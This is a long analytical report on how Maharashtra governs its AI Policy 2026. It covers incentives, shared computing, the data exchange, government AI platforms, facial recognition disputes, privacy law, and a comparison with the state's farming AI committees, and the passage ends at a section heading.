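A large company can wait for a payment or borrow against it. A start-up with a few months' cash may not be able to do either, and it must pay for patents and certification before it can claim a refund. The state could reduce this risk by setting aside money each time the Executive Committee approves an incentive. Approvals would then have to stop when the year's money ran out. Some applicants would be disappointed, but they would know not to count on the money.

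### Jobs and investment that would have come anyway

The Comptroller and Auditor General of India, the national auditor, found weaknesses in how Maharashtra tracks results when it examined MIDC's role in industrial development between 2014 and 2021. MIDC had confined itself to developing and allotting land and lacked an outcome-based approach with details of investment and jobs, according to The Hitavada's *CAG pulls up MIDC* (2023). A summary of the auditor's *Performance audit on role of Maharashtra Industrial Development Corporation* (2023) adds that MIDC gave undue concessions and allotted plots directly to ineligible applicants.

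MIDC deals mainly in land, so the audit does not assess cash subsidies. But subsidies can go wrong in the same ways as help with land. The Technical Committee will have to keep out ineligible applicants, and somebody will have to record how many jobs each subsidised firm creates.

Even an accurate count of jobs would not show how many the incentives had created. Some companies would have invested without a subsidy, because their customers and staff are in Mumbai or Pune. Maharashtra already attracts more foreign direct investment than any other state, with 39.2 per cent of India's total in Startup India's figures for 2024–25. The state can take this as proof that its methods work, but it also suggests that many investors have strong reasons to invest there without incentives.

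The subsidies' value for money depends heavily on how much of the investment would have come without them. Suppose the state pays ₹2,000 crore in capital subsidies and all ₹10,000 crore of investment arrives. If none of it would have come otherwise, the state pays 20 paise (hundredths of a rupee) for each extra rupee of investment and ₹1.33 lakh for each extra job. If half would have come anyway, those costs double to 40 paise and ₹2.67 lakh. If nine-tenths would have come anyway, they rise to ₹2 and about ₹13.3 lakh.

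The true share is unknown, and companies have no reason to reveal it. The state could still learn about it by comparing firms that narrowly qualified with similar firms that narrowly missed out. Where eligible MSMEs outnumber places, it could also choose among them by lottery and compare the winners with the rest. Either method would need investment and employment records from both groups, which the state would have to start collecting before it paid the first subsidies.

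## Projects that involve several departments

The policy aims to spread AI within the government as well as help companies, and departments started without waiting for the committees. In his 29 May speech, covered by News On AIR, Fadnavis listed AI systems for approving building plans, managing government staff, controlling traffic, predicting disasters and detecting health care fraud. The police have MahaCrimeOS AI, which Microsoft helped to build. It digitises criminal investigations, analyses evidence and prepares documents. The agriculture department has a platform that advises farmers on crops and weather.

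An AI system may start in one department but soon need data from another. To spot a false hospital claim, for example, software may have to compare the hospital's bill with the patient's identity and with records of other benefits, which different offices hold. Departments also need many of the same things, such as computing power and good data in Marathi. Under the policy, the state plans to provide these through a shared computing service and a State AI Data Exchange.

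### Shared computing

The state calls its plan for at least 2,000 GPUs "Compute as a Service". A department that wanted to train a model would supply the data and the program, reserve some of the chips for several hours, and receive the trained model. It could also run a finished model on the service, for instance to answer citizens' questions. The service will need a rule about whose work comes first, because a public helpline has to respond immediately, while training can usually wait a few days.

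Accounts differ on who the service is for. In April, Hindusthan Samachar described it as a service for government departments. A month later, Fadnavis said it would give start-ups, innovators and researchers access to the 2,000 GPUs. The state may well intend to serve both groups, which would make the rule on who gets priority harder to write.

The service would be large for a single state. The national programme had 38,000 GPUs, according to *Transforming India with AI* (2025) from PIB, the national government's press office, so Maharashtra's 2,000 would equal about 5 per cent of that. Running all year, they would supply about 17.5 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip working for one hour. The IndiaAI Mission had approved 9.318 million GPU-hours for 237 projects by August, or about 39,000 per project, according to *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*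 (2026) from the news agency ANI. Maharashtra could supply around 445 projects of that size a year if no chip were ever idle.

Departments that are new to AI are unlikely to need so many chips at first, so idle chips look like a bigger risk than long queues. Letting start-ups use the spare chips would be sensible. But a single company training a large language model could quickly create queues by taking hundreds of chips for months.

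The AI department could buy the chips on its own, but other choices would need agreement:

- **Priority:** A department whose work has to wait for another's must accept the rule that put it second.
- **Cost:** If the service is free, departments may reserve more time than they need. If it charges, each department must find the money in its own budget.
- **Security:** The police would have to decide whether case files can go on machines that start-ups also use.
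- **Site:** A new data centre would need land and electricity, which involves the revenue and energy departments.

Maharashtra could rent computing power instead of buying chips that will be out of date in a few years. The IndiaAI Mission has a list of 15 approved computing providers and subsidises the projects that use them. The state could do the same and start sooner than if it bought its own chips. But sensitive government files would then sit on companies' machines, and some departments might refuse to use the service.

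### The State AI Data Exchange

Developers and departments would use the exchange's datasets, including the new ones in Marathi and tribal languages, to build and test AI systems. The planned link to AIKosh would also give them access to national data.

Suppose the state wants a health helpline for speakers of Gondi, a tribal language of central India. The health department might supply recordings of calls. University linguists would transcribe them, and someone would remove names and other personal details. A start-up could then use the recordings and transcripts to train a speech-recognition model on the shared GPUs. Other departments could use the same model for their own helplines.

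The AI department cannot do this alone because it does not own the recorded calls. The health department could release them, but it has no authority to set a standard for other departments. Gondi is written in more than one script, so transcripts would be hard to combine if two departments chose different ones. The departments would also have to agree on who pays for transcription and who is responsible for a leak. Publication through AIKosh needs particular care because the state could not recall copies already downloaded.

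Maharashtra's MahaSarthi project already links departments' records for another purpose. It uses application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one computer system request data from another, to keep information up to date across departments. Swarnim Pradesh reported on 28 October that the state wants to use the combined records to check who qualifies for benefits and whether schemes work. Maha ID, a related system that combines each citizen's information, had already issued more than one crore (10 million) IDs after a limited launch.

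Those projects handle records about identifiable people, whereas data for training AI should usually have the names removed. The state would therefore need more than a copy of MahaSarthi, but many of the same departments would have to cooperate. Fadnavis said Maha ID could expand widely only once all departments had connected their systems, so its expansion has to wait for the slowest department. But the data exchange could open with a few willing departments. Language data would be a good place to start, since public documents in Marathi contain far less private information than medical or police records.

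### Maha AI, Indus and MahaIndus

The state has announced three AI platforms for its own offices since June, and their names are easy to confuse.

| Platform | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Maha AI | 23 June 2026 (report) | To make departments' work more efficient, secure and responsive to citizens |
| Indus | 13 August 2026 (report of approval) | To help about 2,500 officials with research, drafting, translation and data analysis |
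| MahaIndus | 28 October 2026 (launch) | To help officials with drafting, translation, summaries and data analysis, and with searching government orders and comparing bids |

Maha AI's longer name translates roughly as "Maharashtra Hub for Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Marathi newspaper Deshonnati (2026) reported that departments would soon begin using Maha AI.

Indus, a product of the Bengaluru company Sarvam AI, can turn scanned records into searchable text, which would be useful in a government with decades of paper files. Open Magazine's *Maharashtra Puts AI to Work* (2026) reported Sarvam's assurance that the system would run on audited infrastructure in India and that the state could inspect it.

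MahaIndus is very probably Maharashtra's version of Indus, though neither Open Magazine nor Swarnim Pradesh explicitly says so. Sarvam helped to develop it, and it works in 22 Indian languages, as Indus does, and performs most of the same office tasks. MahaIndus also has tools that appear to have been added for the state. GR Expert finds old Government Resolutions and checks how later ones changed them, another tool summarises emails, and a third compares and evaluates bids for government contracts. If a department used the bid tool to choose an AI supplier, software that Sarvam helped to develop could be comparing its competitors' offers.

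It is unclear whether Maha AI is an earlier name for MahaIndus, a wider programme that includes it, or a separate platform. Swarnim Pradesh's account of the October launch does not mention Maha AI. If it is separate, the state may be paying for two systems that do similar work, an overlap that a coordinating committee ought to find.

The state approved Indus in August and launched MahaIndus on the day of the resolution that created the three committees, so the committees cannot have approved either one. Their task will be to decide what happens next, such as whether every department should use the same assistant and whether it should run on the shared GPUs. Fadnavis told departments at the launch that building digital systems was not enough and that they had to start using them. The figure of 2,500 officials comes from the August approval, so it is a poor guide to how many use the system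 now.

### The three new centres of excellence

On 4 December, Prahaar reported on three centres for Navi Mumbai, Pune and Nagpur, with ₹24 crore in funding. It is not yet clear who will pay for or run them. Prahaar used a photograph of Ashish Shelar, the minister for the AI department, which is weak evidence that his department is involved.

The money may come partly from the national government. ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) describes a national scheme to set up 58 such centres with state governments and industry partners. It lists two for Tamil Nadu but gives no figure for Maharashtra. Kerala is building two centres with the IndiaAI Mission for ₹40 crore, or ₹20 crore each, according to *Kerala Launches Rs 40 Crore Twin AI Centres* (2026). Maharashtra's ₹24 crore comes to only ₹8 crore per centre, so its centres may be smaller, or the ₹24 crore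 may be one partner's share of a larger budget.

The centres could also be part of an agreement with a company. Free Press Journal's *Maharashtra To Get AI Centres In Mumbai, Pune & Nagpur* reported that Maharashtra signed one with Microsoft for three centres of excellence in those cities. The Mumbai centre was to analyse maps and satellite images for urban planning and disaster management, according to CoinGeek's *Microsoft signs pact with India Maharashtra for AI centers*. The Pune centre was to work on forensics, and the Nagpur centre on AI research and training, especially for the police.

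Chougule's *IBM to Establish Three AI Centres in Mumbai, Pune, and Nagpur* describes a very similar agreement with IBM. It covers much the same cities and subjects, including forensic research and geographic analysis, though the December announcement names Navi Mumbai, a separate city across the harbour from Mumbai. The state may have planned six centres with the two companies, or both may be partners in the same three.

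Whether the three centres count towards the policy's six depends partly on their subjects. If the December centres are the ones in the Microsoft agreement, only the centre for maps and satellite images fits one of the policy's six fields, urban development. If they are new, they could fit any of the six fields.

There is no evidence that any of the three committees approved the centres. The cabinet, a single department or the national government could equally have approved them. The order that releases the ₹24 crore should name the department that pays and the body that approved the centres.

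### CM-SRISTHI and the risk of duplication

The higher and technical education department has its own research scheme, which will create more centres of excellence. CM-SRISTHI, short for Scheme for Research, Innovations and Technological Hubs in Higher Education Institutions, runs from 2026–27 to 2030–31. Mhamunkar (2026) reported in *Maharashtra Launches 'CM-SRISTHI' Scheme To Boost AI, Quantum Computing, Semiconductors* that the department had issued a government resolution for it by early October.

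AI is one of many subjects in the scheme, along with quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, drones, green hydrogen and space technology. Public universities will set up Schools of Technology for postgraduate, doctoral and postdoctoral research, linked to incubators and research parks. The department also wants foreign universities to open campuses or offer joint degrees. Under a "Meta University" model, several universities and companies would share resources.

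Much of this resembles the AI policy, which also provides for centres of excellence, 12 incubators and a training centre that universities will help to run. The list of AI centres and hubs in the state is now long:

| Source of the plan | Number | Location | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy 2026 | 6 | Across the state | Health, agriculture, education, urban development, Marathi language and culture, finance and revenue |
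| December announcement | 3 | Navi Mumbai, Pune, Nagpur | Unconfirmed |
| Microsoft agreement | 3 | Mumbai, Pune, Nagpur | Geography, forensics, police research and training |
| IBM agreement | 3 | Mumbai, Pune, Nagpur | Governance, law enforcement, forensics, geography |
| CM-SRISTHI | Unconfirmed | Major colleges and universities | AI and other advanced technologies |
| Innovation hubs | 13 | 13 institutions | AI and cloud computing for students |

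On 1 December, Prahaar reported the hubs in the last row, which are part of Udaan, a programme for 5,000 students. The higher education department's committee on AI and data analytics can recommend further projects, according to *Maharashtra Forms AI Governance Committee To Transform Higher & Technical Education System* (Mhamunkar, 2026).

Some of these plans may be the same centres under different names, so adding up the numbers could count them twice. Overlap is not always wasteful. For example, a university could study how language models handle Marathi while the policy's centre for Marathi language and culture built tools for schools and courts, and each would benefit from the other's work. But paying twice to record the same speech would be wasteful, as would buying GPUs for a university while the shared ones stood idle.

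CM-SRISTHI began about three weeks before the Executive Committee existed, so the committee can't be blamed for the overlap between the two plans. It still has time to limit the consequences, because the scheme is in its first year. A simple step would be to publish one list of all the centres, with their subjects, equipment and funding sources. The committee could then ask universities to put their language data on the exchange and to try the shared computing service before buying their own chips. If universities and the AI department are still choosing sites and equipment separately a year from now, the coordination will have had little effect.

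### Whether the Executive Committee can bind other departments

PTI reported in Free Press Journal that the committee will "coordinate AI projects involving multiple departments" but "approve" proposals for incentives. The difference may just be PTI's choice of words, but it suggests that departments keep control of their own projects.

On that reading, the committee could call the departments together, record what each had promised and press those that fell behind. It could not stop the higher education department from opening a centre or make the health department release its data. A GR could give it more power, for example by requiring every department to get the committee's approval for AI purchases, but PTI reported no such requirement.

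The chair is the secretary of the AI department, whom Swarnim Pradesh names as Virendra Singh. In Indian states, additional chief secretaries and principal secretaries run many departments, and both rank above a secretary. Singh may therefore also have to ask more senior officials for cooperation.

Money is even harder for the committee to control, because the state legislature votes funds for each department's work and an executive order can't override that vote. The committee could recommend that the agriculture department pay for its share of the GPUs, but PTI reported nothing that would let the committee take the money from that department's budget. A shared system would be much easier to start if the AI department paid for it in the first few years.

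The Steering Committee is the natural place to take a dispute, since its chair outranks every department head. But it meets rarely, and disagreements between ministers would still have to go to the chief minister or the cabinet.

Fadnavis already does some of this coordination himself. On 28 October he chaired a meeting on MahaSarthi, attended by the chief secretary, Singh and the heads of other departments, and told departments to finish their work on time. Departments are probably more likely to act on his instructions than on a request from the Executive Committee, but a chief minister can't follow up on every delayed dataset.

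The national government has relied partly on consultation. In April it held a workshop that helped ministries assess their data and plan uses of AI. The IndiaAI Mission has identified 762 possible uses across 62 ministries. Turning such ideas into working systems takes longer. In August, ANI reported 62 prototypes and 20 systems in use.

Maharashtra's committee may find it easier to offer departments incentives than to give them orders. If it helps decide how the shared GPUs are used, it could give free computing time to departments that put useful data on the exchange. The health department would then have a reason to prepare its Gondi recordings, even if nobody could compel it to.

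## Who deals with the risks of AI in the state

As departments use more AI, its mistakes can harm more people. A fraud detector can flag an honest hospital, and a camera can misidentify a visitor as a suspect. None of the three committees set up to carry out the AI policy has a reported duty to prevent such harm.

### Overseeing a policy and regulating a technology

Overseeing a policy means checking that the government does what it planned. The Steering Committee might ask how many of the 5,000 MSMEs have received help. A regulator, by contrast, sets and enforces rules for the people who make or use a technology, usually through penalties, bans or licences. It could order a company to switch off a dangerous system even if the company had never asked the state for money.

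Free Press Journal reported in October that the committees' duties are to promote, fund, coordinate and monitor. The reported duties do not include restricting or licensing AI systems, so a company that sells an AI product in Mumbai without seeking an incentive may never deal with the committees. It is unclear whether the proposed Maharashtra AI Mission would fill this gap. Mhamunkar described it as a body to drive AI initiatives and mentioned no duty to control their risks.

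The committees have some influence over firms that seek subsidies. The Technical Committee could include privacy safeguards in its technical requirements, and the Executive Committee could make a subsidy conditional on them. It is not known whether either will do so.

A GR is also a weak tool for regulating private companies, because a ban backed by fines would need a statute. It works much better inside the government, where it can set out what departments must check before they use an AI system. Those departments hold the medical, police and benefit records that could do people most harm, and citizens cannot switch to another government.

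There is a good argument for keeping regulation away from these committees, because officials who must meet targets for investment and jobs would be poor judges of whether to shut down a company's product. Another body would then have to regulate AI.

### The ethical framework and the readiness audits

The government wants Maharashtra to become a national centre for "ethical and inclusive" AI, according to Hindusthan Samachar. The policy's safeguards are the ethical framework and the yearly readiness audit, which make up its seventh pillar.

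The April coverage does not explain what the audit measures, who conducts it or whether the state will publish the results. It is also unclear whether any of the three committees will receive them, though the Steering Committee would be the natural choice.

"Readiness" normally means the ability to adopt something. An auditor might check whether a department has clean data, trained staff and enough computing power. These checks are useful, but they have little to do with harm. The health department could do well on all of them while its fraud detector wrongly flagged one hospital in ten. To find such errors, an auditor would have to compare the system's decisions with the facts.

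A department that audits itself has a reason to report good results. The AI department would know more about the technology, but it is also responsible for getting other departments to use AI. An auditor independent of both would be more credible, especially if the state published the findings.

The framework could be anything from a list of principles to a set of binding instructions. The state could borrow the principles from the national government, whose guidelines are based on seven, according to PIB's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). Turning a principle into a test is harder. "Fairness" has little effect until a department must, for example, measure a system's error rates for women and men separately and reject the system if the gap is too large.

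If the audit year runs from the cabinet's approval of the policy, every department should complete its first audit by 29 April 2027.

### The dispute over facial recognition

The state's most public argument about AI this year was over face verification at Vidhan Bhavan, the legislature's building in Mumbai. Face verification replaced printed passes for both visitors and members for the monsoon session in June, according to Prahaar's *Devendra Fadnavis* (2026).

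Saamana, the party newspaper of the opposition Shiv Sena (UBT), reported that the aim was to reduce crowding. The rule covered ministers, legislators, staff, journalists and the Speaker, who presides over the assembly. The Speaker, Rahul Narwekar, acknowledged in the assembly that technical problems on the first day had caused trouble for officials and journalists, and both groups then received an exemption.

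Such a system turns a photograph of each person's face into a set of numbers. At the gate, a camera takes a new picture, and the software compares the numbers from that picture with the stored ones. The operator chooses how close the match must be. A stricter setting wrongly turns away more people but wrongly admits fewer.

The opposition raised the matter on 30 June, in a debate on the misuse of AI-enabled smart glasses and surveillance devices (Free Press Journal, *Maharashtra Govt To Set Up Expert Panel Within 30 Days*). Aaditya Thackeray of Shiv Sena (UBT) asked how anyone could have built the system without the consent of current and former legislators. He also asked where the data was, which company handled it and what protected it. Aslam Shaikh of the Congress party pointed out that legislators had never registered their biometrics in the building. He argued that if photographs were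 enough to build the database, ordinary citizens had reason to worry about their privacy too.

Yogesh Kadam, the minister of state for home affairs, replied that the matter was outside the government's jurisdiction because the Legislature Secretariat, which runs the building, works under the Speaker. He said that, to the best of his knowledge, the system used photographs that the legislature already had.

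Kadam's point about jurisdiction is reasonable, since a legislature that controls its own premises depends less on the government it is supposed to scrutinise. But it leaves the Speaker to answer Thackeray's questions about storage and security, and it is unclear whether he has. The point about photographs supports Shaikh's argument. A person who provides a picture for an official record has not obviously agreed to facial recognition, and the state holds pictures of millions of people who have never stood for election.

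The practical case for the system is that a legislature needs to know who is coming in, and a gate that checks people against a list of permitted entrants is much less intrusive than cameras that scan a crowd. In *About Face*, a comment piece in Open Magazine, Pillai called the opposition's questions legitimate but found it ironic that politicians wanted to protect their faces, which appear everywhere. He also doubted that face recognition suits such a secure building, except as an extra layer of security, because he considered it more prone to error than a fingerprint or retinal scan.

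Pillai separated privacy from security, which partly answers his own objection. A politician's face is already public, so another copy of the picture reveals little. But once the face also opens a door, someone who can imitate it or tamper with the database may get into the building. Legislators can reasonably ask about firewalls even if they have given up on keeping their faces private.

The AI policy's yearly audit would probably miss the system that caused the dispute. The audit covers government departments, and according to Kadam, the Legislature Secretariat is not under the government.

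### The three panels of 2026

Kadam made a promise in the same debate. Chief Minister Fadnavis had directed the government to have experts write standard operating procedures for the use of AI. Legislators from the ruling parties had also asked for a framework. Since then the state has set up two narrower bodies.

| | Expert panel on AI use | Committee on smart glasses | Committee on AI in higher education |
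|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Minister's promise in the assembly, 30 June | Home department GR, 20 August | Higher and technical education department GR, 21 September |
| Head | Not reported | Head of Maharashtra State Cyber, the state's cyber police | Rajnish Kamat, vice-chancellor of Shivaji University |
| Task | Write working rules for AI | Write rules for smart glasses and other wearable devices | Plan AI projects and recommend an ethical framework |
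| Deadline | Four to six months | Four months, or about 20 December | No final report date; progress reports every quarter |
| Position in early December | Formation unconfirmed | Formed, report not yet due | Formed, first quarter not yet over |

None of the three is known to have reported.

#### The expert panel

The government said it would form the panel within 30 days, by 30 July. If it formed the panel on that date, and the time for the report ran from then, the report would be due between 30 November 2026 and 30 January 2027. It is unclear whether the government has formed the panel.

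*Maharashtra To Form Expert Panel For AI SOPs Within 30 Days* (Mhamunkar) describes the committee's remit as including risks such as surveillance and the misuse of facial recognition. This remit is the closest match to the concerns legislators raised. But the state plans to send the committee's recommendations to the national government, for use in a national policy and legal framework. Maharashtra's departments would not have to follow them unless the state issued its own order.

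#### The committee on smart glasses

The August committee has only one member, an Additional Director General of Police. Mhamunkar reported in *Maharashtra Forms Panel To Frame SOP For Use Of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* that this officer must assess what the glasses can do, including secret recording, live streaming and facial recognition. The officer will then recommend where people may and may not use them, write security and privacy rules, and prepare training for security staff. The places under study include government offices, courts, hospitals, schools, airports and defence sites. The state does not run all of these, so some of the rules may need the national government's agreement.

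This committee may be a reduced form of the one that Kadam promised. He made the promise in a debate about smart glasses, and his own department later set up this committee with a similar deadline. But he had spoken of a group of specialists and of AI in general, whereas the state appointed one police officer to study wearable devices. If it is the same committee, the government formed it three weeks late and left out most of the subject.

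A cyber police chief is well placed to judge how criminals might use smart glasses. But the police may also want such devices, and it is unclear whether the rules will cover officers. In Delhi, a lawyer told the Supreme Court that police had used glasses to map protesters' faces. An outside member with experience of privacy law would have made the committee more convincing on police use of the devices.

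#### The committee on AI in higher education

The September committee has the clearest duty to protect people. According to Prokerala, it must ensure that AI projects comply with data protection law and cybersecurity rules and have human oversight. It will meet at least every three months and send progress reports to the head of its department. The government makes the final decisions on purchases and data sharing.

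The same committee must also find uses for AI, including generative AI, computer vision and systems that forecast risks. Mhamunkar reported plans to combine data on enrolment, examinations and scholarships and to build an early warning system for errors and irregularities. If the system flags a student's scholarship claim as suspicious, human oversight should mean that an official looks at the evidence before stopping the payment, but an official who gets hundreds of alerts a day may simply accept them.

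The committee for higher and technical education has to check projects that it helped to choose. It can invite outside experts and create a working group on cybersecurity, and a separate group on privacy would also help. Its three-year term gives it time to see how the first systems perform. But its remit covers only education, so the police and the health department have no reason to consult it.

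### The national laws on personal data

India's main privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, applies to government bodies as well as companies. The national government is bringing it into force in stages, the most recent of which began in November 2026. Prokerala's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that companies can now apply to become consent managers, which help people give and control consent for the use of their data.

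The wider duties, which matter most for AI projects, and the penalties do not begin until 13 May 2027, according to *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* (Rijo, 2026). *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* (Sharma) gives the same date for the main operating rules. That is 28 weeks after Maharashtra set up its committees, so the state could approve and install a system well before those duties apply.

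The Data Protection Board, a national body, is responsible for enforcing the Act, but it had no chairperson or members on 14 November. The national IT ministry had invited applications for the chair and four other seats on 6 May, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Companies can apply to the board, but it has nobody to assess their applications. If the seats are still empty the following May, citizens will have new rights but no obvious place to complain except a court.

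Even in full force, the Act will restrain the state less than it restrains a private company, because it lets the state process some personal data without consent. Chakravarty (2026) criticised this part of the law in *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*. How much the Act restrains Maharashtra will depend a good deal on whether a project delivers a public service or serves some other purpose, such as watching a protest.

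The Constitution already requires the state to respect privacy, which the Supreme Court recognised as a fundamental right in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India* (2017). The government may intrude on privacy only if the law allows it, the purpose is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate to that purpose. A department that scanned faces relying only on a government resolution, which is not a statute, could have trouble meeting the first condition. Kava and Karunakaran pointed out in *Explained* that India has no law specifically on facial recognition.

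On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear a petition by A.A. Rahim, a member of Parliament, against the Delhi Police's use of facial recognition at a student protest. Rahim described a "complete legal vacuum" and argued that the Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 does not authorise biometric surveillance of people at peaceful gatherings. He also cited a police reply confirming that nobody had assessed the effect on privacy, according to The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026).

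The police disagree. *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests* (Jain, 2026) reported that they told the court the software captured only people with criminal records. This may be true of the matches they keep, but software that looks for known offenders in a crowd normally has to scan everyone else's face too. The court's ruling would also apply in Maharashtra and could decide whether a state needs a statute before its police use such systems.

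### A test case: face recognition in a public hospital

Suppose a start-up in Pune makes a face recognition system and receives a grant under the AI policy. It sells the system to the state health department, which wants to stop people from claiming treatment under someone else's name. Each patient looks into a camera at the hospital desk.

| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Does the start-up qualify for a grant? | Technical Committee |
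| Does it receive the money? | Executive Committee |
| Should the state buy the system? | Health department, presumably under its usual purchasing rules |
| May the hospital scan patients' faces at all? | Nobody named |
| How long may it keep the pictures, and who may see them? | Nobody named |
| Does the system fail more often for some groups of patients? | Nobody named |
| Who helps a patient whom it wrongly rejects? | Nobody named |

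The first two checks concern whether the firm is entitled to public money. Neither is an approval to use the product on patients, although the start-up would be tempted to present the grant that way. A hospital manager might well assume that the state's technical experts had tested the system for safety.

The Technical Committee might ask about privacy, if its undefined technical requirements cover it. But it would probably ask before the start-up had a buyer, and the risks depend on how the buyer uses the software. The same software could unlock an employee's laptop or search for one face in a crowd.

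The unnamed checks matter. If a hospital scanned 2,000 patients a day and the system wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, 20 people a day would have to prove who they were before seeing a doctor. Most could show another document, but an elderly patient without one might go home untreated. The health department would learn of this only if it kept a record of rejections.

The health department's lawyers may look at the legal question, and its readiness audit may touch on the other questions. The patient could sue in the Bombay High Court. After May 2027, the patient could also complain about personal data to the Data Protection Board, if the Board has members by then. All of these checks except the lawyers' advice would probably come after the hospital had started using the cameras.

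Whether a state committee has a duty to check the system depends on who buys it. If a state college bought it, the higher education committee would have an explicit duty to check that it complied with data protection law. If the police bought it to identify suspects, no state committee would have a reported duty to check it, unless the software ran on smart glasses and the August committee's rules covered police officers. A false match by the police could lead to an arrest, which is far worse than a delay at a college gate.

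The state could require a privacy assessment before the Technical Committee recommends any grant for face recognition. That would be easy, but it would not cover departments that buy from unsubsidised companies. A better rule would apply whenever a department buys a system that identifies people. The department would first have to name an official responsible for the system, publish its legal basis and error rates, and give people another way to prove who they are. The government could impose this on its departments through a GR, without waiting for the national Board or any of the panels. The Speaker would have to adopt the same rule separately for Vidhan Bhavan.

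## How the design compares with others in India

Maharashtra designed a similar structure for farming before it created its three AI committees. Its policy for AI in agriculture, *महाराष्ट्र कृषि-कृत्रिम बुद्धिमत्ता (MahaAgri-AI) धोरण २०२५-२०२९*, provides for a steering committee, a technical committee and a full-time office, the AI and Agritech Innovation Centre. In neighbouring Goa, the draft *Goa Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy 2026* proposes a single large council. National guidelines that the Press Information Bureau summarised in February recommend separate bodies for policy, expert advice and safety.

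| | Maharashtra, AI Policy 2026 | Maharashtra, farming policy | National guidelines | Goa, April draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Chief secretary (Steering Committee), AI department's secretary (Executive Committee) | Chief secretary (steering), agriculture secretary (technical) | Not given | Chief minister or another minister |
| Who approves money | Executive Committee, for incentives | Steering committee | No funding role given | Council for budgets, a separate financial authority for each scheme |
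| Outside experts | Not reported | On both committees | Expert committee recommended | On the council |
| Meetings | Steering Committee at least every six months, Executive Committee reviews every quarter | Technical committee "regularly", steering committee not given | Not given | At least every quarter |
| Risk | No reported duty | Technical committee checks privacy, bias and ethics | Main subject of the guidelines | Four risk levels, with conditions for high-risk systems |

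The AI Policy 2026 column is based on news reports and the other columns on official documents, so some of the apparent differences may not be real.

### The farming committees

The chief secretary heads both the farming steering committee and the AI policy's Steering Committee. The farming committee's other permanent members are officials from finance, planning, agriculture, agricultural marketing and IT, and the director of a state farming project. It can also invite people from research institutes, universities, companies, international agencies and civil society.

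This committee is much more involved in individual projects than its AI counterpart is. It gives final approval to each project and its funding, and it approves the Innovation Centre's staffing and guidelines.

The agriculture secretary chairs the farming technical committee. Its members include representatives of agricultural universities and the Indian Institutes of Technology, and one representative each for investors and industry associations. It can also invite lawyers, economists, data specialists, start-ups and farmer producer organisations.

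The members check whether a product works, what it will cost and whether many farms could use it. They must also check that it complies with data protection law, look for bias, assess how explainable the model's results are, and identify high-risk uses. The state could use this list to define "technical compliance" under the AI policy.

An investor on the technical committee might own a stake in an applicant. The farming policy has no rule of its own about when a member must withdraw from a decision, and it leaves detailed guidelines for later.

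### One farming project from proposal to field

Suppose that a start-up in Nashik has software that finds disease on grape leaves from phone photographs. Under the farming policy, its proposal would go through these steps:

1. **Application.** The start-up applies through the Innovation Centre's online portal. It can answer a problem that the Centre has advertised or propose an idea of its own.
2. **First assessment.** The Centre decides whether the product is a new idea that needs development or a proven one that is ready to expand. It then assesses the quality, feasibility and need for state support.
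3. **Recommendation.** The technical committee recommends help for a new idea, such as test plots, laboratory access, equipment or office space, and sets a timetable.
4. **Approval.** The steering committee approves the project and the money.
5. **Pilot.** If the early work succeeds, the technical committee can recommend trials at several sites. The state may then help farmers and the start-up pay for sensors or weather stations.
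6. **Expansion.** After a successful pilot, the state offers limited funding and encourages the start-up to find private investors.

A proven product goes through a shorter process. The technical committee examines its field performance data, and if the steering committee approves, the state subsidises the equipment and subscriptions farmers need, paying the money directly into their bank accounts.

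Paying in stages limits the loss when a product fails. If the software cannot tell disease from dust, the state loses what it spent on the early work but has not yet paid for sensors in several districts. The AI policy's detailed rules could divide payments in the same way.

The Innovation Centre's many roles are a weakness in the farming process. Its staff can help a start-up write its proposal, then assess it, and later monitor the project. The Centre also serves as the technical committee's secretariat. Staff who have worked on an application for weeks may find it hard to recommend against it. The policy calls for outside evaluations, which would help, but they come after the state has spent money.

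The agriculture secretary is also involved at every stage, supervising the Innovation Centre, chairing the technical committee and sitting on the steering committee. The AI policy may better separate the technical check from the sponsoring department, depending on who chairs its Technical Committee. But the farming policy has a stronger final check, because the chief secretary, finance and planning all take part in the decision.

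### Why the AI policy may need a faster route

The AI policy gives funding decisions to a lower-ranking committee than the farming policy does, probably because of the number of applicants. A committee of senior state officials would not have time to examine help for 5,000 MSMEs one firm at a time.

Even the farming committee could have trouble keeping up with approvals. The policy sets aside ₹350 crore for projects, which would pay for 175 projects if the average one needed ₹2 crore. Approving each project separately for development, pilot and expansion would take 525 decisions, or about two a week over five years. The committee would have to approve projects in batches or rely heavily on the technical committee's advice.

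The AI policy's Executive Committee can meet more often, and its chair knows the subject. But finance and planning officials may lose the direct say they have over each approval under the farming policy.

### The farming budget

The farming policy has a total budget, while the AI policy, as reported, does not. The agriculture department plans to start with ₹500 crore and add more if progress justifies it.

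| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Support for AI projects | ₹350 crore |
| Shared digital systems and university centres | ₹50 crore |
| Training for staff and farmers | ₹50 crore |
| Innovation Centre | ₹30 crore |
| Annual global conference and hackathons | ₹20 crore |

Projects receive 70 per cent of the money. The second line includes ₹20 crore for AI centres at four agricultural universities. Each centre gets ₹5 crore, even less than the average for the three centres announced in December.

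The ₹30 crore for the Innovation Centre pays for a full-time staff, which the AI policy does not yet have. The Government of Maharashtra lists 13 kinds of post for the Centre, including a managing director, a chief technology officer, AI specialists, a finance expert and a legal adviser. The proposed Maharashtra AI Mission could be a similar office. The Centre may later become a separate company or mission unit, and so could the AI Mission.

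The two policies also overlap. The farming policy provides for a farm data exchange and a testing environment for new products, while the AI policy has its own data exchange and a Centre of Excellence for agriculture. The Nashik start-up might qualify for a start-up grant under one policy and pilot funding under the other, and the reports on the AI policy contain no rule for such cases. IT officials sit on both farming committees, which should help them notice a double claim.

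### How to judge the farming committees

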